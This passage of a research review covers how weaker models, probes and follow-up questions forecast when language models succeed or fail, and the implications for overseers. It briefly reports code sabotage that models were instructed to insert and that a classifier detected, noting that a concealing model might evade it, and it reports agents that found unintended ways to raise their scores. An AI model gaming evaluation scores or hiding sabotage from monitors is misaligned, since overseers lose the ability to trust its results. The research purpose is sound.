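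This result undermines the assumption that weaker targets are easier to predict, but it doesn't show that they are harder for every kind of forecast. The statistical predictor had access to the target's answers to other questions about the same case. Without such answers, even a self-consistent model can be hard to predict. A strong predictor can also do well on a weak target by solving the task itself, as larger models did when they graded smaller models' visible answers.

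A single model is also only partly consistent with itself. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times and asked for a probability repeatedly after each line of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from which line of reasoning the model took, which a predictor can't know without seeing the reasoning.

The results for the two targets in Levy and colleagues' study fit the idea that training matters more when the target is weak. On FEVEROUS and RuleTaker, the frontier models' forecasts of counterfactual sensitivity had correlations of 0.57 to 0.65 for OLMo, but only 0.42 and 0.52 for the smaller Qwen. The trained forecasters scored about 0.66 and 0.65 on the two targets, so training nearly closed the gap between them. However, OLMo and Qwen come from different families, so size may not be the reason Qwen was harder for the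 frontier models to predict.

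## Weaker models predicting when stronger ones succeed

The most capable models tend to be the most self-consistent, which should make them easier to predict. But a developer can use only weaker models to predict its strongest one, and they can't solve everything it can. Zhu and colleagues tested how much this matters when predicting only whether the stronger model will answer a question correctly. They used fifteen openly available models as predictors, two stronger models as targets, and six benchmarks. The idea came from *Weak-to-Strong Confidence Prediction*, a 2024 workshop paper by an overlapping team (Yang, Zhu and colleagues).

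*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) trained strong models on a weak model's labels, whereas here the weak model only predicts when the strong one succeeds.

### From a question to a probability

The researchers first run the strong model on a set of questions and mark each answer right or wrong. They then give the weak model the same questions without the answers. As the weak model reads a question, it produces a long list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents the question's content. The researchers train a small classifier, or probe, to estimate from the embedding whether the strong model was right. In its simplest form, a probe of this kind computes

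$$P(\text{strong model is right} \mid q) = \sigma\bigl(w \cdot e(q) + b\bigr)$$

where $e(q)$ is the embedding of question $q$, training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The weak model never has to answer the question. Once the probe is trained, each forecast takes one pass through the weak model and none through the strong one, whereas many other ways of estimating confidence require running the strong model several times.

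With embeddings from Llama 3 8B, the AUROC was 0.834 on the trivia set TriviaQA but only 0.643 on MMLU. Forecasts were also weaker on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions that require more reasoning. The results held when the researchers changed the strong model's decoding method or how they combined the weak model's internal states into an embedding.

Larger predictors did not reliably do better. Zhu and colleagues found that size mattered less than "representational compatibility", which is how well a weak model's embeddings fit the pattern of the strong model's successes. This would explain why a small model can predict better than a larger one, but it helps a developer choose a predictor only if compatibility can be estimated before collecting the strong model's results. Larger predictors did do better at grading visible answers, because they could solve more of the questions.

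### Why the weak model need not know the answer

Models tend to find the same questions hard, so a weak model can help predict a strong model's success on questions it can't answer itself. It may be unable to name the director of a forgotten silent film, but its embedding can still reflect that the title is obscure. The probe then learns from the marked answers how well the strong model tends to do on obscure questions.

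This may be why trivia was easier to forecast than exam questions. One can see how obscure a name is by reading a trivia question, but often has to try solving an exam problem to find out how hard it is. Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions can't explain much of the gap. If a model could answer 80% of the questions correctly without guessing and picked randomly among four options on the rest, a predictor that identified exactly which questions it guessed on would still have an AUROC of about 0.97.

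A small probe may also miss information that fuller training would use. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned whole models, which did better on MMLU with the answer hidden, though for different targets.

*Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (2023) proposed using a weaker model whose probabilities are available, such as Llama 2, as a surrogate source of confidence estimates for GPT-4 and Claude 1.3. Those two models didn't give users access to their internal probabilities, and their stated confidence had AUROCs of only 0.60 to 0.65.

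### What the wording of a question gives away

Some of this skill requires no language model. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) includes two simple predictors of whether a model will solve a mathematics problem. One uses only the words in the problem, giving more weight to rare ones, and the other uses only the problem's length. The table compares their AUROCs with those of a probe on the target model's internal activity. The targets were two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math, and each was judged on the answer it gave most often in five attempts.

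| Evidence | MATH, 1.5B target | MATH, 7B target | GSM8K, 1.5B target | GSM8K, 7B target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the problem | 0.70 | 0.68 | – | – |
| Words in the problem | 0.771 | 0.761 | 0.582 | 0.568 |
| The target's internal activity | 0.838 | 0.845 | 0.717 | 0.784 |

On MATH, a predictor that only counts words closes most of the gap between chance and the score of a probe inside the target. MATH covers several branches of mathematics at several levels of difficulty, so a problem's words are a good indication of how hard it is. Word counts help little on GSM8K, whose grade-school word problems all look alike. On AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, the word-based predictor scored 0.529 for the smaller target and 0.840 for the larger, and these results are too erratic to interpret.

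A weak model's embedding is therefore worth using only if it beats word counts on the same questions. It may not on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to predict the successes of 41 models from four representations of the question. One was an embedding from an OpenAI language model, and another counted short sequences of items in the text. None of the four was consistently the best. They used three kinds of classifier with each representation, which gave 492 pairs of target and predictor. Most pairs had AUROCs close to chance, and the best were near 0.7.

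Pacchiardi and colleagues also fine-tuned small language models as predictors but left them out of the main results because they were not competitive. Earlier work they review was more encouraging. In one case, smaller models predicted larger models' performance well enough to nearly halve errors and computation on certain tasks. People seem to be poor at such forecasts. In one public challenge, they barely beat random guessing when predicting GPT-4's successes.

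### How many answers an overseer can accept

When an overseer uses forecasts to screen questions, rejecting more of them usually leaves fewer errors among the accepted ones, but it also makes the target less useful. PredictaBoard measures this trade-off with what Pacchiardi and colleagues call the predictably valid region:

$$\text{PVR}(\varepsilon) = \frac{\text{number of questions with forecast} \geq \tau_\varepsilon}{\text{number of questions}}$$

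Here $\varepsilon$ is the error rate the overseer will tolerate, and $\tau_\varepsilon$ is the lowest cutoff that keeps the target's error rate on accepted questions at or below $\varepsilon$. A PVR of 0.6 at 5% tolerance means the overseer can accept 60% of questions and expect at most one wrong answer in 20.

In the earlier example, the target answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and the predictor flags 20, half of which the target misses. An overseer that tolerates 20% errors can accept every answer without the predictor. One that tolerates 12.5% can accept the answers to the 80 unflagged questions, 10 of which are wrong. One that tolerates only 10% can't safely accept any, because the predictor doesn't distinguish safer unflagged questions from riskier ones. Yet this predictor's AUROC, 0.69, is close to the best in PredictaBoard.

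The real results follow the same pattern. The most accurate target answered about 75% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly. At 20% tolerance, the best predictor-target pairs could accept a good share of the questions. That share fell sharply at 10% and was near zero for every predictor at tolerances below 5%. The best pairs at one tolerance were often not the best at another. The leading pairs all had targets in the top quarter for accuracy, so a large region of accepted questions can reflect a good target as much as a good predictor.

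Zhu and colleagues report that their probes improved the strong model's accuracy on accepted questions by up to 17.9%. How useful this gain is depends on how many questions the overseer had to reject to get it. In the example above, rejecting 20 questions raises accuracy from 80% to 87.5%, but half of the rejected answers would have been right.

Both kinds of predictor also did worse on unfamiliar questions. When Pacchiardi and colleagues trained classifiers on MMLU-Pro and tested them on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the acceptable regions shrank and different pairs performed best. Zhu and colleagues found that their probes transferred poorly between datasets. They recommend using the probes only on the kinds of question for which someone has already collected the strong model's results.

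### Asking the target follow-up questions

PredictaBoard doesn't let predictors use the target's answer, partly so that the target can't manipulate them and partly to avoid running it where it will fail. In *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025) instead let the target answer, then asked it roughly 50 yes-or-no questions, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?" and "Are your responses free from bias?" GPT-4 wrote most of the questions.

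They recorded the probability that the target gave to "yes" each time and trained a linear classifier to predict from these probabilities whether the answer was right. The classifier is a simple statistical rule, much weaker than the target, but it uses the target's replies as evidence. These replies can be useful even if they are false. For example, if a model becomes slightly less likely to call itself unbiased when its arithmetic is wrong, the classifier can use that difference.

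The table gives AUROCs for grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and competitive programming (Code Contests). The middle column gives results for semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much they differ in meaning.

| Target and task | One question about confidence | Semantic entropy | Follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 0.453 | 0.750 | 0.775 |
| GPT-4o mini, mathematics | 0.547 | 0.555 | 0.732 |
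| GPT-3.5, programming | 0.424 | 0.535 | 0.680 |
| GPT-4o mini, programming | 0.522 | 0.560 | 0.792 |

Asking the target whether it was confident in its answer was almost useless, but the full set of questions worked fairly well. Part of the advantage comes from training, because the classifier could learn from marked answers how to weigh its many inputs, while each of the other methods produces a single score. Another weakness is that GPT-4o marked the solutions, so the classifier may partly have learned which answers GPT-4o marks as correct, rather than which are correct.

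Sam and colleagues also tested whether a classifier trained on one model's replies works on a stronger model, which would let a developer prepare a predictor before the stronger model exists. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, a classifier trained on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 had an AUROC of 0.841 on the 8-billion version. One trained on the 8-billion version scored 0.830 on the 70-billion version. Most of this performance came from a single question about the stronger model's confidence in its answer, which scored 0.793 and 0.782 on its own. All three models belong to the same family, so the result may not hold for a stronger model from another family.

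The follow-up method also transferred well between datasets. For Llama 3 70B, a classifier trained on SQuAD scored 0.896 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and one trained on Natural Questions scored 0.793 on SQuAD. Classifiers trained on the model's internal states fell to chance in both directions. An internal state consists of thousands of numbers, so a classifier can easily pick up patterns peculiar to one dataset. Zhu and colleagues' probes also use internal states, so this may be one reason they transfer poorly.

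The same kind of classifier can detect sabotage. Sam and colleagues secretly instructed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini to put bugs in their code, and the classifier distinguished these copies from clean ones with 99% and 100% accuracy. However, it had been trained on labeled examples of both, and the models were following instructions and weren't trying to hide the sabotage from an overseer. A model that was trying to hide it might answer the follow-up questions differently.

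### Forecasting a model stronger than its predecessors

All of these predictors except the transferred follow-up classifier learned from the target's own results. A developer with a new model has few such results and may want to supplement them with records of earlier, weaker models. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested how well this works for forecasting a model's overall score.

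The study compared eleven statistical methods on 19 benchmarks, with at least 84 models per benchmark. Each method had to estimate a target model's score on a whole benchmark from that model's results on only 50 questions. It could also use the complete results of other models, called source models. The simplest method reports the target's average on 50 randomly chosen questions and ignores the source models. The others use the source models to choose more informative questions, to learn how a score on 50 questions relates to the full score, or both.

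In the interpolation test, the researchers picked three quarters of the models at random as sources and used the rest as targets. In the extrapolation test, the sources were the worst-performing half of the models and the targets the best 30%. They repeated each test 100 times. These are the average errors, in percentage points, for six of the methods:

| Method | Interpolation: similar targets | Extrapolation: stronger targets |
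|---|---|---|
| Average of 50 random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on 50 random questions | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 random sets | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Joint optimization of questions and regression | 3.0 | 8.2 |
| Ability-and-difficulty model with clustering (GP-IRT) | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Sample average with a correction (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 |

When the targets resembled the sources, nearly every method beat the plain average, and the best had about 42% less error. When the targets were stronger, only the corrected average beat the plain average overall. The method that did best on similar targets was worse than the plain average on all 19 benchmarks. More data about the target barely helped. With 200 questions instead of 50, the simple regression was still off by 11.1 points, compared with 2.0 for the plain average.

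The regression probably fails because it learns how sample scores relate to full scores only from weak models. If none of them scored above 60%, it has no examples of how a model that scores 85% overall does on the sample. The errors also grew as targets became less similar to the sources. Similarity here is how often two models succeed and fail on the same questions, beyond the agreement expected by chance given their overall accuracy.

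The corrected average is safer because it starts from the target's own answers. It uses the source models' results only to judge whether the sampled questions were easier or harder than the rest:

$$\text{estimate} = \bar{s}_{\text{asked}} + \frac{N-n}{N}\left(\hat{s}_{\text{unasked}} - \hat{s}_{\text{asked}}\right)$$

$\bar{s}_{\text{asked}}$ is the target's actual average on the $n$ sampled questions, $N$ is the number of questions in the benchmark, and the terms with hats are averages forecast from the source models' results on each question. Suppose the target gets 60% of its 50 questions right, and the forecasts are 62% for those questions and 58% for the other 950. The sample was apparently a little easier than the rest, so the estimate falls to about 56%. If the source models' results don't help predict the target's, the correction tends toward zero and the estimate is roughly the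 plain average.

Even for stronger targets, this method beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, but it reduced the error by only 12.6%, compared with 30.4% for similar targets. With 200 questions, the reduction for stronger targets was 2.3%. Zhang and colleagues point out that a developer could instead test the target on more questions. For stronger targets, a plain average of 100 questions had an error of 3.1 points, lower than that of any method with 50. For similar targets, the plain average of 100 questions had an error of 3.3 points, and the simple regression did better with 50. These are the paper's own averages, and they contradict its claim that the plain average of 100 questions also wins for similar targets.

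The extrapolation test is harder than forecasting most real releases. A developer forecasting its next model would have records of the best existing models, not just the worst half, and the new model might be only slightly better. On ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, Zhang and colleagues used source models with accuracy below 80%. The regression still worked for target models in that range but became less accurate as the targets' accuracy rose above 80%. The risk of a poor forecast therefore depends on how far a new model exceeds its predecessors, which a developer can't know before testing it.

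Zhu and colleagues' probes avoid this kind of extrapolation because they are trained on the strong model's own graded answers. But researchers have to collect new answers for each new model and each new kind of question. Fifty graded answers are enough to estimate a model's overall score to within about 5 points on average, but a probe needs many more to learn which questions the model will miss.

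## Strong models trained on a weaker model's labels

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI trained strong models on weaker models' answers, including the mistakes. They wanted to know whether people could train an AI system more capable than themselves, and they used the weak models as stand-ins for the people. Because each strong model was in effect trained to predict a weak model's answers, the experiment also shows how much of a weaker model's behavior a stronger one picks up.

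### The experiment

For *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Collin Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute differed by a factor of up to ten million. For each task, they split the data in half. They fine-tuned a small model, the supervisor, on the correct labels for one half and had it label the other. They fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels. They also trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels and used its score as the ceiling.

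Their main measure was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is 60% accurate, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered 12 points of a 20-point gap, so the PGR is 60%. If the student is only as accurate as its supervisor, the PGR is zero.

Students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting. On 22 language tasks converted to yes-or-no questions, GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the performance gap, though the median was only about 25% with the smallest supervisor. On chess puzzles, PGR was near zero with the weakest supervisors and could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. PGR was only about 10% for predicting which of two ChatGPT responses a person would prefer. Burns and colleagues attribute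 the gains to what the student learned before the experiment. They argue that a model that already represents the task well needs the labels only to indicate which task to do.

### How often students repeat their supervisor's errors

A student that learned its training task perfectly would give the supervisor's answer to every new question. It would therefore predict the supervisor perfectly, but its performance gap recovered (PGR) would be zero. To get a high PGR, the student has to differ from the supervisor on some questions, which makes it a less accurate predictor.

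The share of new questions on which student and supervisor agree is in effect a cross-prediction score. A model that always gave the correct answer would agree with a 60%-accurate supervisor 60% of the time, so any agreement above 60% must come from repeated errors. Suppose that, on 100 questions, the 72%-accurate student agrees with the supervisor on 54 of the 60 that the supervisor gets right. It must then get 18 of the other 40 right and repeat the supervisor's error on 22, so the two agree on 76% overall. In all three settings, Burns and colleagues found that without special measures, agreement was often well above the supervisor's accuracy, so the students were learning some of the errors.

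The strong students learned more of the weak supervisor's errors as training went on. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised PGR by about 15 points compared with training to the end, but finding the peak requires the correct answers.

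Larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller students did, although their greater capacity should have made the errors easier to fit. Burns and colleagues call this surprising and suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller models, at least with limited data. A simpler explanation may partly account for the trend, since a small student would miss many of the questions the supervisor found hard whatever labels it trained on, and two models that both get a yes-or-no question wrong necessarily give the same answer. The researchers don't separate these shared errors from copied ones.

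They also changed the training objective to discourage copying, by adding a confidence term:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(f, \hat{f})$$

$f$ is the student's probability of "yes", $f_w$ is the supervisor's, and $\hat{f}$ is the student's own prediction rounded to 0 or 1. CE is cross-entropy, a penalty for mismatch, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the new term. If the supervisor wrongly gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 and the student gives it 0.30, ordinary training pulls the student up toward 0.70. With $\alpha$ at 0.75, the value for the largest students, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.70 + 0.75 × 0, or about 0.18, so training lowers the student's probability toward 0.18 instead.

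For the largest student and smallest supervisor, the confidence term raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It also made students worse predictors of their supervisors' labels. Agreement fell, mainly because students repeated fewer of the supervisors' mistakes. In a few settings, students agreed with the correct answers more often than with the labels they had trained on.

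Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, provide the missing separation between copied and shared errors. They ran the experiment on 15 of the language tasks with 12 pairs of open models, using the confidence term throughout. The supervisors had roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters and the students 7 to 9 billion. The researchers sorted new questions by whether the supervisor was right and whether a strong model trained on correct labels was right. These are the average rates at which the student gave the supervisor's answer:

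| Supervisor | Strong model trained on correct labels | Student gives the supervisor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 97% |
| Right | Wrong | 42% |
| Wrong | Right | 28% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 88% |

The 28% is the best estimate of copying, because the strong model could have answered those questions correctly. It may be somewhat high, since about a tenth of predictions changed when the researchers changed only which random half of the data a model was trained on. The 88% mostly reflects questions that the student would have missed anyway. On the training questions, where the student had seen the supervisor's wrong label three times, it repeated about 44% of the errors that the other strong model avoided.

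EleutherAI, an open research group, replicated the basic result with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. The student was more accurate than its supervisor on all 21 datasets where there was room to improve, even though the researchers had kept the version of the student that best predicted the supervisor's labels on held-out questions.

They tried to increase the gain by having the student relabel its own training data, removing the labels that looked most doubtful, and training simple classifiers on the student's internal activity, but none of these helped consistently. The confidence term helped on 16 of the 21 datasets, which could be chance (*p* = 0.08 or 0.14, depending on the test). It had also made little difference at this model size in the original experiment. The replication used only one pair of models, so it can't show whether larger students copy fewer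 errors.

### Why students don't copy more

A student may fail to repeat the weak model's error because it can't learn the pattern behind it, in which case strong models are poor predictors of weak ones. Or it may be able to learn the pattern, but training leads it to the correct answer first. The experiment would then be little evidence of how well a strong model could predict a weak one.

Theorists have developed both ideas. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) reviews work in which students improve on their supervisors because they can't fit the supervisors' mistakes. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists other explanations, including stronger regularization (a penalty that keeps the student's solution simple) and stopping training early. The experimenter chooses both, and a student trained differently might copy its supervisor more. *The Capabilities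 and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) accordingly warns against training the strong model for too long.

Burns and colleagues tested whether the kind of error matters by simulating supervisors that were equally accurate but made different mistakes. Students learned the errors quickly when the wrong labels were all on the longest prompts. Random errors had no pattern to learn, and the students' accuracy often kept improving.

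They then made the supervisor's label trivial to copy by adding a sentence to every prompt that stated it, such as "I think this is incorrect. What do you think?" The average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002, and with the confidence term it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046. Strong models therefore don't reliably give correct answers when an easier rule fits the labels. But the student could read the label in the prompt, so this isn't evidence that it could have predicted the label from the question alone.

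What a student learns seems to depend on which rule is easiest to find. EleutherAI's researchers explain that the labels fit the weak model's habits better than they fit the truth, but the truth starts with a higher prior in the student. That advantage isn't guaranteed. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that train a model without labels or with labels for easy questions only, and none worked reliably when the data contained a feature more prominent than truth.

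Strong students are likely to learn a weak supervisor's errors when those errors are based on a simple cue. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, illustrate this with photographs of cows, which usually stand in pastures, and camels, which usually stand in deserts. A weak supervisor may identify the animal by its background. In their mathematical model, a student with enough labels always beats the supervisor if unusual pictures, such as a cow in a desert, are equally common in both models' training data. If the shares differ, the student's gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference, and it can disappear no matter how many labels the student gets. Their experiments on image benchmarks support the theory.

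Accidental errors are probably harder to pass on than systematic ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) shows that a student is more likely to beat its teacher when it approximates an average of the teacher's predictions, and that making the student larger can lead it to do so. Averaging would remove accidental errors and keep systematic ones, which may be why larger students copy their teachers less. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) adds that how a student represents the data determines which of its teacher's errors it inherits, so two students can inherit different errors from the same labels.

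The training method can matter as much as the models. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two people spent a week improving known methods for a pair of Qwen models, with 0.5 and 4 billion parameters, and reached a PGR of 0.23. AI agents running on Claude then reached 0.97 with the same pair. A student that close to its ceiling can't be repeating many errors that the ceiling model avoids. Anthropic's longer account reports that the agents also found unintended ways to raise their scores, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the improvement did not carry over to production. Still, PGR differed fourfold between methods, so the rate of copying probably isn't a fixed property of two models.

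### What a direct test would need

In these experiments the student gives one answer to each question, and the researchers treat it as both the student's own judgment and its imitation of the supervisor. A student that knows the correct answer is B but expects the supervisor to choose C can't express both. A direct test would have the model give its own answer and its prediction of the supervisor's answer separately, so that it could predict an error without repeating it.

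Researchers would also need to train predictors of several sizes on the same record of one weak model's answers, telling each to forecast that model. They would leave out the confidence term and choose the length of training by how well each predictor forecasts the weak model's held-out answers. Prompting a strong model to imitate another's mistakes, without training, is a related but separate test.

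The score should measure how well the predictor anticipates the target's errors, especially on questions the predictor can solve. Two suitable measures would be the AUROC for predicting which questions the target will miss and how often the predictor names the exact wrong answer. One baseline would be a simple rule based on the question's wording, and another would be a second copy of the weak model trained on the same record. If the copy predicted the target's errors better than a much larger model did, similarity to the target would matter more than capability. Retraining the target on different data would show how many of its errors are accidents that no predictor should be expected to anticipate from general principles.

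### Errors that models share

An overseer with no record of the target's behavior might forecast its errors by assuming that the target resembles the overseer. Goel and colleagues measure how similar models' mistakes are. The raw agreement rate is a misleading measure of this similarity because accurate models often agree by chance. Two models with unrelated errors will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions if each is 90% accurate, but on only 50% if each is 50% accurate.

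Their measure, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement or CAPA, corrects for this:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Observed agreement, $c_{\text{obs}}$, is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each chose according to its stated probabilities. Different wrong answers count as disagreement. Expected agreement, $c_{\text{exp}}$, is how often two models with these accuracies would agree if their errors were unrelated. For example, on questions with four options, two models that each give the correct option an average probability of 0.8 have an expected agreement of 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or about 0.65. If their observed agreement is 0.75, CAPA is about 0.28. A CAPA of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

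The researchers divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. On both MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, the models' mistakes were more similar in the more accurate groups. The trend was steeper among models trained to follow instructions, perhaps because developers use similar data for that training. Question difficulty explained little of the trend.

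Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same trend with a simpler measure. Among 71 models on a version of MMLU, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, but it also rose with the two models' accuracy when the researchers controlled for company.

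An overseer can forecast another model's behavior by assuming that the model resembles it. The trend makes this assumption more useful for peers than for weaker models. Goel and colleagues compared only models of similar accuracy, but they expect weak models to resemble strong ones less. Even where the errors overlap, a strong overseer makes too few errors to account for all of a weak target's.

Suppose an overseer answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and a weaker target answers 70. They both miss 8 questions and, at the 60% rate, choose the same wrong answer on about 5 of them. If the overseer uses its own answers as forecasts of the target's, it predicts about 5 of the target's 30 wrong answers and none of the 22 errors on questions the overseer gets right. About 73 of its forecasts are right, compared with 70 for forecasts copied from the answer key. If the target were a peer that also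 answered 90 correctly and missed the same 8, those 5 would be half of its errors.

Shared mistakes also distort how an overseer grades answers it can see. Kim and colleagues found that judges without an answer key overrate models weaker than themselves, because a judge accepts wrong answers it would also have given. The judges underrate stronger models, whose correct answers differ from the judge's mistakes. In one of Goel and colleagues' examples, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the smaller Qwen scored 41%. Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge tended to get higher marks, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

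Consulting several strong models may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and finds an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Their errors in forecasting other models' behavior may be similarly correlated.

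## Asking strong models to reproduce a weaker answerer's mistakes

Researchers can ask a strong model to answer as someone weaker would, mistakes included, instead of training it on a weaker model's labels. In most of these tests, the weaker answerer is a human learner, not a language model.

Part of the difficulty in imitating either a student or a weaker model is that a strong model has to set aside what it knows to give a wrong answer. If capable models can't do this for students, they may well struggle to do it for weaker models.

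Findings about students' mistakes carry over less well to weaker models. Education researchers have written extensively about students' misconceptions, and strong models have probably read much of this work, but much less has been written about what a particular small model gets wrong. But models may resemble one another more than they resemble students. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models four exams and ranked the questions by how hard they were for the models. That ranking correlated only weakly to moderately with the students' results (0.13 to 0.39). A strong model that predicts students badly might therefore still predict a weaker model fairly well.

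### Judging what students find hard

The four exams were the US medical licensing exam, a Cambridge test of English reading, and the verbal and mathematics parts of the SAT, a US college admission test. Li and colleagues showed each model the questions with their correct answers and asked it to rate their difficulty. They then compared the ratings with difficulty measured on real students. These are the rank correlations for eight of the models:

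| Model | Medicine | English reading | SAT verbal | SAT mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
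| Llama 2 7B | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

No model averaged above 0.44, and the mean for all 21 was 0.28. The weakest models scored close to zero, so Li and colleagues' conclusion that scale does not reliably help is too strong for the lower end of the range. The larger model also had the higher average in all five pairs from the same family and generation. This trend did not hold at the top, where GPT-5 did worse overall than GPT-4.1, though GPT-5 was the best of all the models on the medical exam.

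Some of GPT-5's shortfall may come from the rating scale. On the SAT, models could only rate questions "easy", "medium" or "hard", and the advanced models overestimated students. A model that rates nearly every question easy produces almost no ranking, even if it could make finer distinctions. Averaging each model's ratings over several versions of the prompt raised GPT-5's average correlation from 0.34 to 0.47 and GPT-4.1's from 0.44 to 0.51, which cut the gap between them from 0.10 to 0.04.

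Combining models helped on some exams. On SAT mathematics, the averaged ratings of the best 14 models scored 0.66, compared with 0.56 for the best single model. But the researchers picked the models by how well they matched the students, which nobody would know in advance, so 0.66 is an upper limit. On the medical exam, adding other models to the best one lowered the score immediately.

Newer models seem to be better at judging question difficulty. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, report a correlation of 0.44 for Claude Opus 5 on 201 of the same medical questions. GPT-5 had scored 0.36 on the full set of 667, but the difference is within the margin of error for so few questions. Their comparison of six open models is clearer, because all six had the same prompts and questions. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 0.35 on the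 medical licensing exam, while its predecessor, Gemma 3 27B, scored 0.08. Asking the models which of two questions was harder, and combining about 40 such comparisons per question, raised these scores to 0.42 and 0.17. Gemma 4 also beat two models with about 120 billion parameters, so parameter count was a poor guide to how well a model judged difficulty.

### Playing a weaker student

A model can judge difficulty without making mistakes, so Li and colleagues also tested what they call proficiency simulation, in which the prompt tells a model to act as a weak, average or strong student. They had models both rate difficulty and answer the questions this way.

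Strong models' accuracy barely changed when they were told to answer as weak students. GPT-5's fell from 92.4% to 91.4% on SAT mathematics, and GPT-4.1's rose from 88.8% to 91.5% on the SAT verbal questions. Li and colleagues call this the curse of knowledge. It matters most in medicine, where more than 90% of the models solved 70% of the questions that students found hardest. However, the prompts barely described a weak student and contained no examples of students' errors, so the results show what a model does by default more than what it could do with a record of errors to copy.

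Asking a model to play a single kind of student had an erratic effect on how well it rated difficulty. Averaging the ratings across different kinds of students helped most models, including GPT-5, but the researchers attribute this to reduced noise rather than successful role-play.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the difficulty ratings reflected the models' own limits. If a model rates the questions it gets wrong as harder than the ones it gets right, its ratings will have an AUROC above 0.5. The average was 0.56, and the highest was GPT-5's 0.67. They interpret this as a serious lack of self-awareness, but the test is indirect, because the models saw the correct answer when they rated difficulty and weren't asked whether they would get the question right. GPT-5 also missed only about 2% of the SAT verbal questions, so its score there depends on roughly 30 errors.

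Role-play works better for forecasting the results of a whole class. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) had open models play classes of up to 300 students at four skill levels, answering 631 mathematics questions from a US national assessment. The share of simulated students who got a question right correlated with the real share at up to 0.78 for a single model and up to 0.82 for a combination of three. When the researchers instead asked the models what percentage of students would succeed, the correlations were close to zero, and GPT-4o reached at most 0.15.

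Acquaye and colleagues report that models weaker at mathematics simulated students better. Gemma 2 27B, which solved 74% of the questions, had the 0.78 correlation, while Llama 3.3 70B solved 92% and simulated students relatively poorly. But ability can't be the whole explanation, and something else about the Gemma models seems to help. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 27B solved about the same share of the questions (81% and 83%), yet their correlations for eighth-grade students were 0.44 and 0.72.

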